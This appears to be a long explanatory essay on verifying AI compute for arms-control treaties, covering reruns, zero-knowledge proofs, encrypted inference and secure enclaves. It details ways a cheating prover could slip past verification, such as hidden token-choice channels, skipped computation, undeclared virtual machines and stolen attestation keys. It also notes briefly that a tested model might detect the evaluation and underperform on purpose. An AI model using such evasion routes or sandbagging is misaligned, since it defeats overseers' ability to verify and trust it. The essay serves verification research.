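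The guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to calibrate the monitor. A new model, new software or a change in what users ask could require recalibration. Under a treaty, someone would have to make sure that the company's calibration data came from honest traffic, as with Kimpson's power detector.

Slow leaks matter more to a treaty verifier than to a company protecting its weights. A theft that takes years may not harm the company, because the model will be out of date by then. A state that breaks a treaty may already own the weights and want only the results of a secret computation. A leak of a million bits a second could carry about 2.7 million hidden answers a day, at 4,000 bytes per answer. The best argument for exact reruns is that they leave no room for a hidden message in the answers they check. But the verifier checks only a sample, so a prover willing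 to risk detection could still falsify a few other answers.

### Whose machine, and whose walls

So far we have assumed that both sides trust the sealed cluster. In practice, one side has to supply the computers, and the other will distrust them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two ways to divide control. The prover can rerun the answer on its own machine inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can use its own machine inside an enclosure that the prover controls.

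When the company's machine runs inside the verifier's enclosure, the sampled conversation stays on hardware the company chose, and no processor from a rival government handles the text. The verifier controls the walls and cables, so it could try to hide a sensor that picks up signals from the chips. The company would want to inspect the enclosure for such a sensor.

The verifier worries that the company's machine will give false results. Cankaya concedes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that using the company's own technology to catch the company seems fallible, and relies on isolation to make it work. The rerun happens on a copy of the company's system that has no contact with the original. If the copy receives only the prompt, the declared settings and the seed, it has to produce the answer without having seen it. A device outside the copy can then hash the new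 answer and compare that hash with the one from the gateway. A message hidden in the original answer would be missing from the new one, so the hashes would differ. But a single honest rounding difference could also make them differ, so this arrangement depends on exact reruns.

When the verifier's machine is inside the company's enclosure, the verifier knows exactly which program is running and can tolerate small differences in the recomputed answers. But this means a machine built by a foreign government reads users' conversations in plain text, and critics can reasonably object that it might leak them.

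Supporters can reply that the company can shield the room, inspect everything that enters or leaves, erase the machine's memory after each session and release only information agreed in advance. A rigged machine could encode information in its verdicts, but 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts a day amount to only 400 bytes. The company can also rerun the same answers, so it would notice a "fail" that should have been a "pass".

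This reply holds as long as the shielding works. Radio signals from memory chips would need about 250 years to leak a large model, but they could carry a day's sample of 13 megabytes in 28 hours, or sooner if the machine compressed the text. A leak too slow to threaten the company's weights could therefore expose nearly every conversation in the sample.

Running routine checks on the company's own machine seems safer for users, provided exact reruns prove reliable on the largest models. In Cankaya's design, the verifier also controls a replay device for looser checks. If the verifier sent only one challenge in 20 to that device, the device would process about 160 of the example service's billion daily answers. The remaining option is to replace the rerun with a zero-knowledge proof, so that the verifier's machines don't have to process any conversations.

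## Cryptographic proofs and encrypted inference

The company generates a zero-knowledge proof on its own machines and sends it to the verifier. The verifier runs a short program to check the proof and learns whether a permitted model produced the recorded answer. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the model. It also doesn't have to trust the company's chips, because even a rigged machine can't produce a convincing proof of a false statement. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large language models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion weights.

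A zero-knowledge proof system has three properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether someone without the secret, who knew the verifier's random questions in advance, could write a fake transcript that looks just like a real one. If so, a real transcript can't give the secret away.

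This kind of completeness is separate from the completeness of a company's declarations, so a company could use a proof system with perfect completeness and still declare only half of its work.

### Writing a model as equations

The company starts by committing to the model's weights. An ordinary hash is not enough, because the company must later prove facts about the weights without revealing them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that first encodes the weights as a list twice as long, in which changing a single weight changes more than half of the entries. The system then builds a Merkle tree over the list. The verifier can check a few random entries and be confident that the company is using the committed weights.

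Designers also have to build a version of the model that works in whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer and the rounding in ordinary inference can vary.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime number p. Results wrap around as on a clock, so if p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. Solberg uses a p of about 2.1 billion, which fits the way chips handle numbers. A cheat could exploit the wrapping, because an equation can hold in the field but be false in ordinary arithmetic. For example, 121 and 20 count as the same number when p is 101. To prevent this, Solberg's system also proves that the numbers stay too small to wrap where they shouldn't.

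Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, but steps such as rounding and exponentials don't translate neatly into multiplication and addition. For those steps, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

### A sum-check by hand

Suppose one layer multiplies its inputs A by the weights B, and the prover claims that the result is C:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
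- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The verifier could redo the multiplication, but for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns this would take about 69 billion multiplications. The sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, avoids nearly all of them. With p = 101, it works like this:

1. Once the prover has fixed its claim, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. The prover uses the 3 to blend the rows of A: (1 − 3) × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8). In the same way, it uses the 2 to blend the columns of B, which gives (7, 9). Blending C both ways gives 121, which is 20 in this field.
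2. If C is correct, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 20. It does, because the sum is 121. For the larger matrices, this sum would have 4,096 terms.
3. The prover draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line a(x) = 7 + x passes through 7 and 8, and b(x) = 7 + 2x passes through 7 and 9. It sends the verifier their product, g(x) = 49 + 21x + 2x².
4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, or 20.
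5. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204, or 2. It now has to check only one product, a(5) × b(5) = 12 × 17, which is also 204.

The number 17 combines the weights, and the prover uses the commitment to prove it is correct. The 12 combines the layer's inputs, which are the outputs of an earlier step, so it is also a claim about that step's outputs. The check works backwards in this way from the answer to the prompt.

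If the prover lies and puts 51 in C instead of 50, the blend of C becomes 127, which is 26 modulo 101, so the prover has to send a different g whose two values add up to 26. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two of the 101 possible values of x, so a random x exposes the lie at least 99 times in 101. Solberg's system draws its random numbers for this step from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the chance of missing a lie is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum with 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

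The prover and verifier don't have to exchange messages. The prover can hash everything it has written so far and use the result in place of the verifier's random number. If it then changes what it wrote to suit that number, the number changes too.

None of this is zero-knowledge yet, because values such as 17 reveal a little about the weights. Systems that hide the weights cover these values with random masks. Sable does not mask them, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight. At 3,200 proofs a day, a company that used Sable for a secret model would reveal all its weights in about six days.

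### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion weights

Early systems proved only small models or parts of the calculation. According to Solberg, zkLLM (2024) handled models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per inference, and zkGPT (2025) took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepProve* that the zkGPT proof covered only a single token. Their system proves every token of an answer, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent model from Google. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. NANOZK, another recent system, proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work.

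FlashProve applies similar ideas to a much larger model. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that anyone can download. Maverick is divided into many specialised subnetworks, so it uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The prover's work grows with the number of weights used per token, and it loads the weights from ordinary memory a piece at a time, so one GPU is enough. It generates the proofs in batches after the model has answered the requests.

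Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these figures:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of memory |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
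| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB, plus a one-time download of 6.5 MB |
| Time to verify a proof | 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, 21 seconds with one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

The team also proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, and they gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The software that produces the protocol's proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there could leak the weights, though it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

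Anthropic has its own reasons to want this technology, including protection against insiders who tamper with a deployed model (*AViD Workshop 2026*). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could also help verify rules on the pace of AI development. The release is only "intermediate progress", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

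### What one proof covers

The speed of 111 tokens a second counts every token the prover processes, and most of them may be part of the prompt. According to Solberg, a proof by default uses a window of 1,024 tokens and establishes only that the next token is the one the model scored highest. At 111 tokens a second, one H100 therefore proves one new token about every nine seconds.

FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer. This setting must accept tokens other than the top-scoring one because chat services usually draw tokens at random, and FlashProve does not check the random draw. A company could therefore send a hidden message by choosing among the acceptable tokens, which exact reruns would prevent.

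A truncated answer also passes verification, because it is checked as a shorter answer. This matters less under a treaty with a gateway, since the gateway's hashes fix the full length of the output that left the building.

A bigger difficulty is that FlashProve proves the integer version of the model. On two sets of text, that version's top choice differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the example service ran the ordinary model, always picked the top-scoring token and proved one token for each of 3,200 daily challenges, it would fail roughly 220 to 300 of them a day without having done anything wrong. To avoid this, the company would have to serve the integer version to its customers.

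Sable is built for that arrangement, and its proofs are much stricter. Each one covers every token of the answer, the point at which the model stopped, and the random draw, whose seed depends on a number the user supplies. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as computing them took. The integer version of that model chose a different top token from the original at 13.7% of positions. The effect on users is probably smaller than this figure suggests, since the integer versions of two newer models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Without zero knowledge, Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

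FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is also tight, because the earlier conversation and any hidden instructions from the company count toward it. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens. Attestable, a startup, announced a system in August with a window of about that size, though it labels its measurements "alpha" results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

### The price of proving a sample

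Proving every answer is infeasible for now. At FlashProve's speed, proving a billion requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 107,000 H100s a full day, and the example service has less than a tenth that many chips. The company would also use up its commitment to the weights in about 24 minutes, and making a new one takes 39 minutes.

Proving only the 3,200 requests drawn for a random check is surprisingly cheap:

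- 3,200 × 1,024 tokens ≈ 3.3 million tokens
- 3.3 million ÷ 111 tokens a second ≈ 29,500 seconds, or about 8 GPU-hours

That is about 0.003% of the example service's daily computing. The proofs would take up 60 gigabytes, and one processor thread could check them in about 19 hours. One commitment would last 14 years.

This calculation assumes that one proof covers a whole request. If the verifier required a separate default proof for each token of a 300-token answer, the company would need about 100 H100s running continuously, or 1% of the service's chips. That would be expensive but not absurd. Proofs for longer conversations would cost more. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384, so 3,200 proofs a day would cost about $200 at the shorter length and $900 at the longer.

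Better hardware may reduce this overhead, though perhaps by less than some headline speedups. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a custom chip design for sum-checks that is up to 2,756 times faster than software on an ordinary processor, but only about five times faster than a good GPU system.

Proving only parts of each calculation also reduces the work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes leaving the service's normal software unchanged, committing to a record of the calculation, and proving a random selection of its steps. Each step has to match the recorded numbers only within the rounding error that its type of calculation allows, so the company doesn't need an integer version of the model.

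The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as for sampled answers, but Song's design is built to catch cheating only when bad steps reach a set share of the computation, half by default. A company could therefore skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose this setting for commercial cheating, because a company that swaps in a cheaper model usually gets nearly every step wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take about 6.6 times as many samples and raise the cost by a similar factor.

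Even 10% is generous for a treaty. Song also leaves out "exotic" cheats designed around the proof system itself. One of them, which blanks out the early part of a conversation above a certain layer, could save about 70% of the computation needed to process the prompt. A state with a team of engineers might try this, though a business probably would not. The design is also at an early stage. Proving one response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the zero-knowledge argument for this faster version is still incomplete.

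### Who would see the prompt

FlashProve hides the company's weights from the user. As Razzaq describes the system, the user is the verifier and already has the prompt and the answer. An inspector who took the user's place would need to see both texts to check the proof, even though the weights would stay hidden.

Song's design also hides the company's standing instructions and the model's hidden reasoning, but the verifier still has the user's request and the visible reply. Sable exposes more, since its proofs reveal some of the model's internal numbers. Solberg also warns against combining different customers' requests in one proof, because checking it would leak their prompts to one another.

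A treaty needs a proof that keeps the conversation secret as well. The inspector would hold only the gateway's commitment c and the commitment to the permitted weights. The company would prove that it knows a prompt x, an answer y and a random number r such that H(r, x, y) = c and the permitted model turns x into y. The inspector would learn that the recorded conversation came from the permitted model, but nothing about its content.

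The extra hashing is a minor obstacle. Solberg has built a version of the BLAKE3 hash function that works inside a proof. When a GPU proves many 64-byte blocks together, each takes less than three millionths of a second. A 4,000-byte conversation has 63 blocks, so proving its hash at that rate would add less than a thousandth of a second.

The steps between the hash and the model are harder to prove. The gateway hashes packets, but the model takes tokens as input. Sable's users convert their own text into tokens, so they know the proof is about the right question. An inspector who can't see the text can't do this, so the company would have to prove that it correctly unpacked the packets, added its standing instructions and converted everything into tokens. None of these systems proves all of that while hiding the user's words. The proof would also need padding to a standard length, or its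 size might reveal how long the conversation was.

A missing proof could itself reveal information. Song points out that if the company can produce proofs for some conversations but not others, the difference depends on hidden numbers, and an observer could learn about them by watching many requests. In Sable's integer model, the calculation is undefined for some inputs, so an honest prover cannot produce a proof for them. Under a treaty, the company would have to explain the missing proof, and the easiest way would be to show an inspector the conversation.

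Such a proof would still have advantages over a rerun. No conversation would enter a machine that the other government built or enclosed, so the governments would not have to agree on a shielded room. The company could also delete a sampled conversation as soon as it had made the proof, and inspectors could check the proof years later.

### Inference on data the company can't read

In all these systems, the company itself still reads the prompt. Encrypted inference prevents this. With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt, the company runs the model on the encrypted prompt without being able to decrypt it, and the user decrypts the result.

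With secret sharing, the user splits every number between two or more machines. To hide the number 7 when p is 101, the user might send 64 to one machine and 44 to the other. These add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101, but each looks random on its own. To add two hidden numbers, each machine adds the shares it holds. To multiply two hidden numbers, the machines have to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

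Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing are both slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) cites a homomorphic system that took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with a 110-million-weight model. In the paper's own tests, SIGMA, a secret-sharing system, took 22 seconds per token with a 7-billion-weight model, so a 300-token answer would take nearly two hours. Secure enclaves can hide prompts from the company with far less overhead, but users must trust the hardware.

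However, Pal and colleagues found that when inference is already encrypted, checking which model answered adds almost no overhead. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the encrypted prompt and arranges for the model to process them separately from the real text. The company can't tell which tokens are tests. The user then compares the model's scores for the test tokens with a table of correct scores that a trusted party computed in advance.

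In experiments by Pal and colleagues, the scores identified the model very clearly. Rounding differences on honest hardware moved the scores by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale. The smallest model change tested, a single extra training step on one text, moved them by at least 471.

A company could still cheat by running the right model on some tokens and skipping others. With secret sharing, it can see where each token begins and ends, even though it can't read them. If it skips one random token in a long prompt, the tests will probably not catch it. Pal and colleagues therefore add one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens. A small program on the user's side must then recognise the pattern in the results, and a company that skipped a token would have only a 1% chance of guessing it.

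The program recognises the noise correctly for about 99% of tokens, but every token has to pass. If the errors were independent, a 128-token prompt would pass only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸), and the user would reject most honest answers. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method's soundness and completeness are both imperfect.

The method was reportedly about 15 times faster than zkLLM, taking 38 minutes to produce and verify a 100-token answer, compared with ten hours. That comparison is now out of date. FlashProve can prove a window of 1,024 tokens from a much larger model in about nine seconds, although it doesn't hide prompts from the company.

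A treaty would also change who has a reason to check. Pal and colleagues assume a user who wants to catch a dishonest provider, but a weapons laboratory that asks its own government's data centre to run a forbidden model won't report the violation. Inspectors could pose as customers and send test prompts, which would reveal nothing about anyone else's conversations. The provider could not recognise the tests by their content, although it might recognise the inspectors' accounts. But the tests would only show which model the public service uses.

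The method also assumes that the weights are public and that the machines holding the shares don't collude. A government could order two companies on its own territory to pool their shares. Two rival governments, such as the US and China, would be less likely to cooperate, so each could run one of the machines. But few users would be happy for their privacy to depend on that rivalry. The distance between the machines might not slow them down much, since SIGMA took about 22 seconds per token even over a simulated long-distance connection.

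### Work that nobody proves

A proof of declared work provides no evidence about undeclared work. If 100 of the example service's 10,000 chips were training a forbidden model, the company could still produce a valid proof for every answer in its declarations. Encrypting the prompts wouldn't help detect the training either.

Song states explicitly that a proof shows the company has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip performed it. The company could process its customers' queries on unregistered machines in another building and use the registered ones for something else. Network taps and guards would have to rule that out.

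According to Razzaq, the uses Anthropic has in mind include confirming that hardware is serving inference. Proofs can make the declared token count more trustworthy, but the inspector also needs to know how fast the chips work to convert tokens into chip-hours. If the company claims that each chip handles 800 tokens a second when it can really handle 1,000, every proof would still pass while a fifth of the company's computing capacity, equivalent to 2,000 chips, is free for other purposes.

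## Secure hardware that attests to the software it runs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't show which chip did a calculation. A secure enclave comes closer, because the chip itself signs a report, called an attestation, on the software it has loaded. Enclaves also need far less computation than proofs. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that enclave protection added less than 7% overhead to most typical requests to a language model. The example service could make up for that with about 750 more chips, whereas FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. However, relying on an attestation means trusting the chip that signed it, which a proof doesn't require.

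### From start-up to the release of a key

Early enclaves held one small, specially written program. Newer ones hold a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer, so a company can move its existing software in with few changes. The operator's own software could normally read everything in a virtual machine's memory, but here it sees only encrypted data. The parts that Gloria Z describes work together roughly like this:

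1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate that lets outsiders recognise the key's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The chip combines each hash with the result so far: new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece). The final value is the measurement. Changing any piece of software changes the measurement.
3. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the processor.
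4. The software inside the enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
5. A user's phone sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the public key.
6. The phone checks the signature, compares the measurement with a list of approved software, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent. Without that number, a dishonest operator could reuse an old report.
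7. The phone encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

A company can protect its model weights in the same way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a design that keeps the weights encrypted in ordinary storage. A key server releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's attestation. An operator who alters the software can still start the enclave, but its measurement no longer matches the expected value, so the enclave never receives the key and can't decrypt the weights.

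Language models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory, so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs sign their own attestations and encrypt the data they exchange with the main processor. The largest models need many GPUs working together, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of the connections between those GPUs.

### One prompt, four designs

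Suppose someone asks an iPhone whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the question needs a larger model than the phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens next. The phone gets a short list of servers and checks that each one's attestation matches a version of Apple's software in a public log. It then encrypts the question so that only those servers can read it. The request carries a single-use pass that shows it is legitimate without identifying the user, and travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. The server deletes the question after answering it. Apple's engineers can't log in to the server remotely, and it has no general-purpose logging.

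Apple promises to release the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so outside researchers can look for flaws. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the most demanding requests run on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software and planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

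Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which a Pixel phone sends its question through a similar relay with a similar anonymous pass. The main difference is that Google's own systems check each server against internal reference values and give a secret key to the servers that pass. The phone then confirms that the server has the key, so the user has to trust Google to do the comparison honestly. Google publishes hashes of the software, but in November 2025 it was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

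WhatsApp's version uses AMD processors. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone compares the measurement with a ledger that a third party keeps, which makes it harder for Meta to approve a special version of the software to spy on one person.

| Design | Who checks the server's software | What outsiders can examine | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
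| Apple | The user's device, against a public log | The software of every production release | Yes |
| Google | Google's systems, against internal records | Hashes of the software, and a summary of an outside audit | Yes |
| WhatsApp | The user's device, against a third party's ledger | An outside security review | Yes |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The model owner's key server and, optionally, the user | Source code, if the parties publish it | No, it is a reference design |

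The three running services are part of products with very many users, but they handle only certain features. Google's first uses included suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that WhatsApp now also offers an "Incognito Chat" with its AI assistant.

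The design by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs distinguishes between protecting the model and protecting the user's data. An enclave can do either or both. If the service provider decrypts prompts before passing them to the enclave, the weights stay secret but the provider can read the conversations, even though it could truthfully say that it uses "confidential inference".

Some of these services may also start keeping long-term records of what users tell them. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced persistent memory that would work across a user's devices. An attacker who defeats the protection of a service with memory might get years of conversations, rather than only those in progress.

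### An inspector in place of the user

A treaty inspector could request the same attestation as the phone does and compare it with a list of software that both governments had approved. Gloria Z points out that the inspector would not see anyone's data, and that the same check could show that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance.

The approved software would perform tasks that otherwise require logs or transcripts. It would hash a model's weights as it loaded them and refuse any model not on the treaty's list. It could also run any required safety filters. It would count the tokens and chip time used for each answer and, at regular intervals, add the totals to a tamper-evident log, such as a growing Merkle tree whose root the inspector holds.

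If the example service logged hourly totals for each chip, it would produce 240,000 log entries a day. At 200 bytes each, the entries would take up 48 megabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for the conversations. Each total would cover about 4,200 answers, so it would reveal little about any one user, except on chips that served a single customer or in the quietest hours.

This arrangement also avoids the main privacy drawback of the network gateway, which requires the company to keep conversations in case an inspector challenges them. If the enclave's software has already checked the model, the company can delete the text at once. Gloria Z suggests that a second enclave could rerun a random sample as an extra check. It would have to do so before the first enclave deleted the conversations, but neither government would need to read them.

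Harack and colleagues describe a more cautious version. The enclaves in the company's data centre only produce commitments to their data and code. The company later reveals the true data inside a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together, and software there tests whether the work complied with the rules. The states must put more trust in a shared building but less in the approved software's results, because they can run new tests on old work. This version also brings back the need to keep the data.

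### A secret test of a secret model

If a treaty required states to test their models for dangerous abilities, the developer would want to keep the weights secret, and the examiner would want to do the same with the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype that runs the test without revealing either side's secret to the other.

The enclave starts and attests to its software. The developer encrypts the model for it, and the examiner encrypts the test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases a single score. The hardware signs a certificate that links the hashes of the model and the test to that score, and the enclave publishes the certificate in a log. Later, a user who sends a prompt to an enclave running the model gets a signed statement that the answer came from the model with that score. A developer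 who passed the test with a harmless model therefore couldn't use its certificate for a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the system on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model compressed to fit. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
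|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A test of a million tokens would take more than six days in this enclave but under an hour and a half on the GPU. The slowdown comes mostly from the lack of a GPU, which Amazon's enclaves couldn't use, since the same type of processor is almost as slow without the enclave. The paper's introduction gives a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this is for a processor without the enclave. The prices above imply about 48 times with it. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs with enclave support, though they didn't build such a version.

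The compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the lower score comes mainly from compressing the model and shortening its context. That matters because treaty inspectors would need to know what the full model can do. The enclave also can't stop a model from deliberately doing badly. It hides the questions so the developer can't prepare for specific ones, but a model might still detect that it is being tested.

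### What the measurement leaves out

An operator can sometimes change what a program does without changing its code, because software often reads settings when it starts. If the measurement doesn't cover those settings, the attestation looks the same whichever ones the operator chose.

The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks examining WhatsApp's Private Processing system. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The review found that an operator could use certain start-up settings to compromise the protected machine. It also found that attestations were not guaranteed to be recent and did not show whether the machine belonged to Meta. A genuine AMD processor in an attacker's possession might therefore have passed as one of Meta's servers. Meta fixed most of the issues before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp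 private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*.

Trail of Bits also noted that outsiders couldn't reproduce the software image. A measurement is only a hash, so an inspector needs a way to connect it to readable source code. The most convincing way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this central to their design, because whoever controls the build could otherwise secretly add something that isn't in the published code.

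Gloria Z warns that if the software hashes a model's weights too early in loading, for example before compressing them, the hash may not uniquely determine what the chip runs. The operator could then run an altered model under an approved hash without breaking the hash function.

Even a complete measurement shows only which software is running, not that the software is free of flaws. In 2026 Apple awarded $150,000 to a researcher who found a flaw in its private service, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Attestation does not protect against this kind of flaw, because the flawed program is the approved one. Operators also have to retire old versions quickly, because an attacker can deliberately load a version with a known hole if a key server still accepts it. A treaty would have to set a deadline for states to install each update, and inspectors would have to disregard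 any report from the old version after that.

### The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in autumn 2025. Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven, used a device costing about $50 to defeat protections on Intel and AMD servers. WireTap recovered an attestation key from an Intel server. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from newer Intel and AMD machines, including attestation keys in some cases. TEE.fail also showed that someone with such a key could make AI work appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it wasn't.

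Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks worked, but replied that their enclaves are not meant to stop attackers who have physical access to the machine. AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. That position is defensible for a cloud company with guards and locked cages, but under a treaty the guards would work for the party suspected of violating it.

Software attacks can be carried out without entering the building. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let someone in control of a server's main software interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors. AMD issued updates. Gloria Z doesn't think the large number of such flaws proves the approach hopeless, since complex systems always have bugs and engineers can fix many of them. But a treaty would have to work during the months between when a flaw is discovered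 and when it is fixed, and a state that found a flaw first would keep it secret.

Chips have performance counters, which record events such as how many instructions a program has executed. An inspector could compare these counts with the work a company declared. However, the CounterSEVeillance attack showed that the counters on AMD processors can reveal secrets from inside an enclave, because the counts depend partly on the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want enclaves to switch such counters off. As a compromise, the approved software could read the counters itself and release only hourly sums, but then nobody would have an independent reading to check the software against.

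### The company that holds the keys

Someone who knows a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key, can sign a false report without having the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia decide which keys count as genuine for their own products. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised a similar objection to Apple's original service, in which Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and effectively owns the attestation keys. An iPhone owner already trusts Apple with the phone, so this may not add much risk.

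It is a serious problem between rival states. All the companies named above are American, and Chinese inspectors would have to believe that the US government had never obtained a signing key from any of them. American inspectors would have the same doubts about Huawei. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

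Inspecting chips can't establish that none have been rigged. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip after it has been made, except perhaps with techniques that destroy it. If 1% of the chips were rigged, dissecting a random sample of 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of including a rigged one, and the chips would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. But inspectors might not recognise a rigged chip even under an electron microscope.

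### Other work on the same machine

An attestation covers only one virtual machine. The operator can run a forbidden model in another one alongside it, and the isolation that protects users also prevents the approved software from detecting it. Gloria Z calls this the "gaping hole" in the plan, because even a small hidden share of a large data centre could exceed a low training cap.

Requiring every registered chip to attest would help only if the attestation covered everything on the machine. For its own reasons, Apple treats all the software on a server in Google's data centres as something it must verify, including the software that creates virtual machines. Apple and Google have also built an open-source version of the software that creates virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. A treaty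 could require a version that refuses to start any unlisted virtual machine.

Inspectors could also test a chip without warning. They might ask it to calculate something from the permitted model's weights, with a deadline it could meet only if the weights were already in memory. A chip that had swapped them for another model would answer too late. This wouldn't catch a chip with enough memory for both models, and inspectors couldn't test chips missing from the register. They would therefore still need to check the approved software's totals against power meters and network taps.

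### Why a state is a harder opponent

Apple's designers considered a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server with a tamper switch, and an outside observer watches part of the process. If someone breaks into a server anyway, the relay and the anonymous passes prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to it. An attacker who wants one politician's messages would therefore have to compromise a large part of the system, and Apple would probably notice.

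These defences do little against a state that wants its own machines to sign false reports, because it can choose which machines to open and doesn't need to intercept any particular user's messages. Suppose the state wanted to hide the work of 100 chips, in servers with eight chips each. If inspectors kept a register of chip identities, one stolen key would not be enough, because they would see the same identity in several places. The state might have to extract keys from 13 servers, which would be a small job for an intelligence agency that controls the building, even if it would be an enormous one for a dishonest employee.

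The Confidential Computing Consortium, which represents the technology's suppliers, aims to make attacks on running enclaves too expensive to be worthwhile. A thief would weigh that expense against the value of the stolen data, but a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would be willing to spend much more.

### Hardware that both sides could accept

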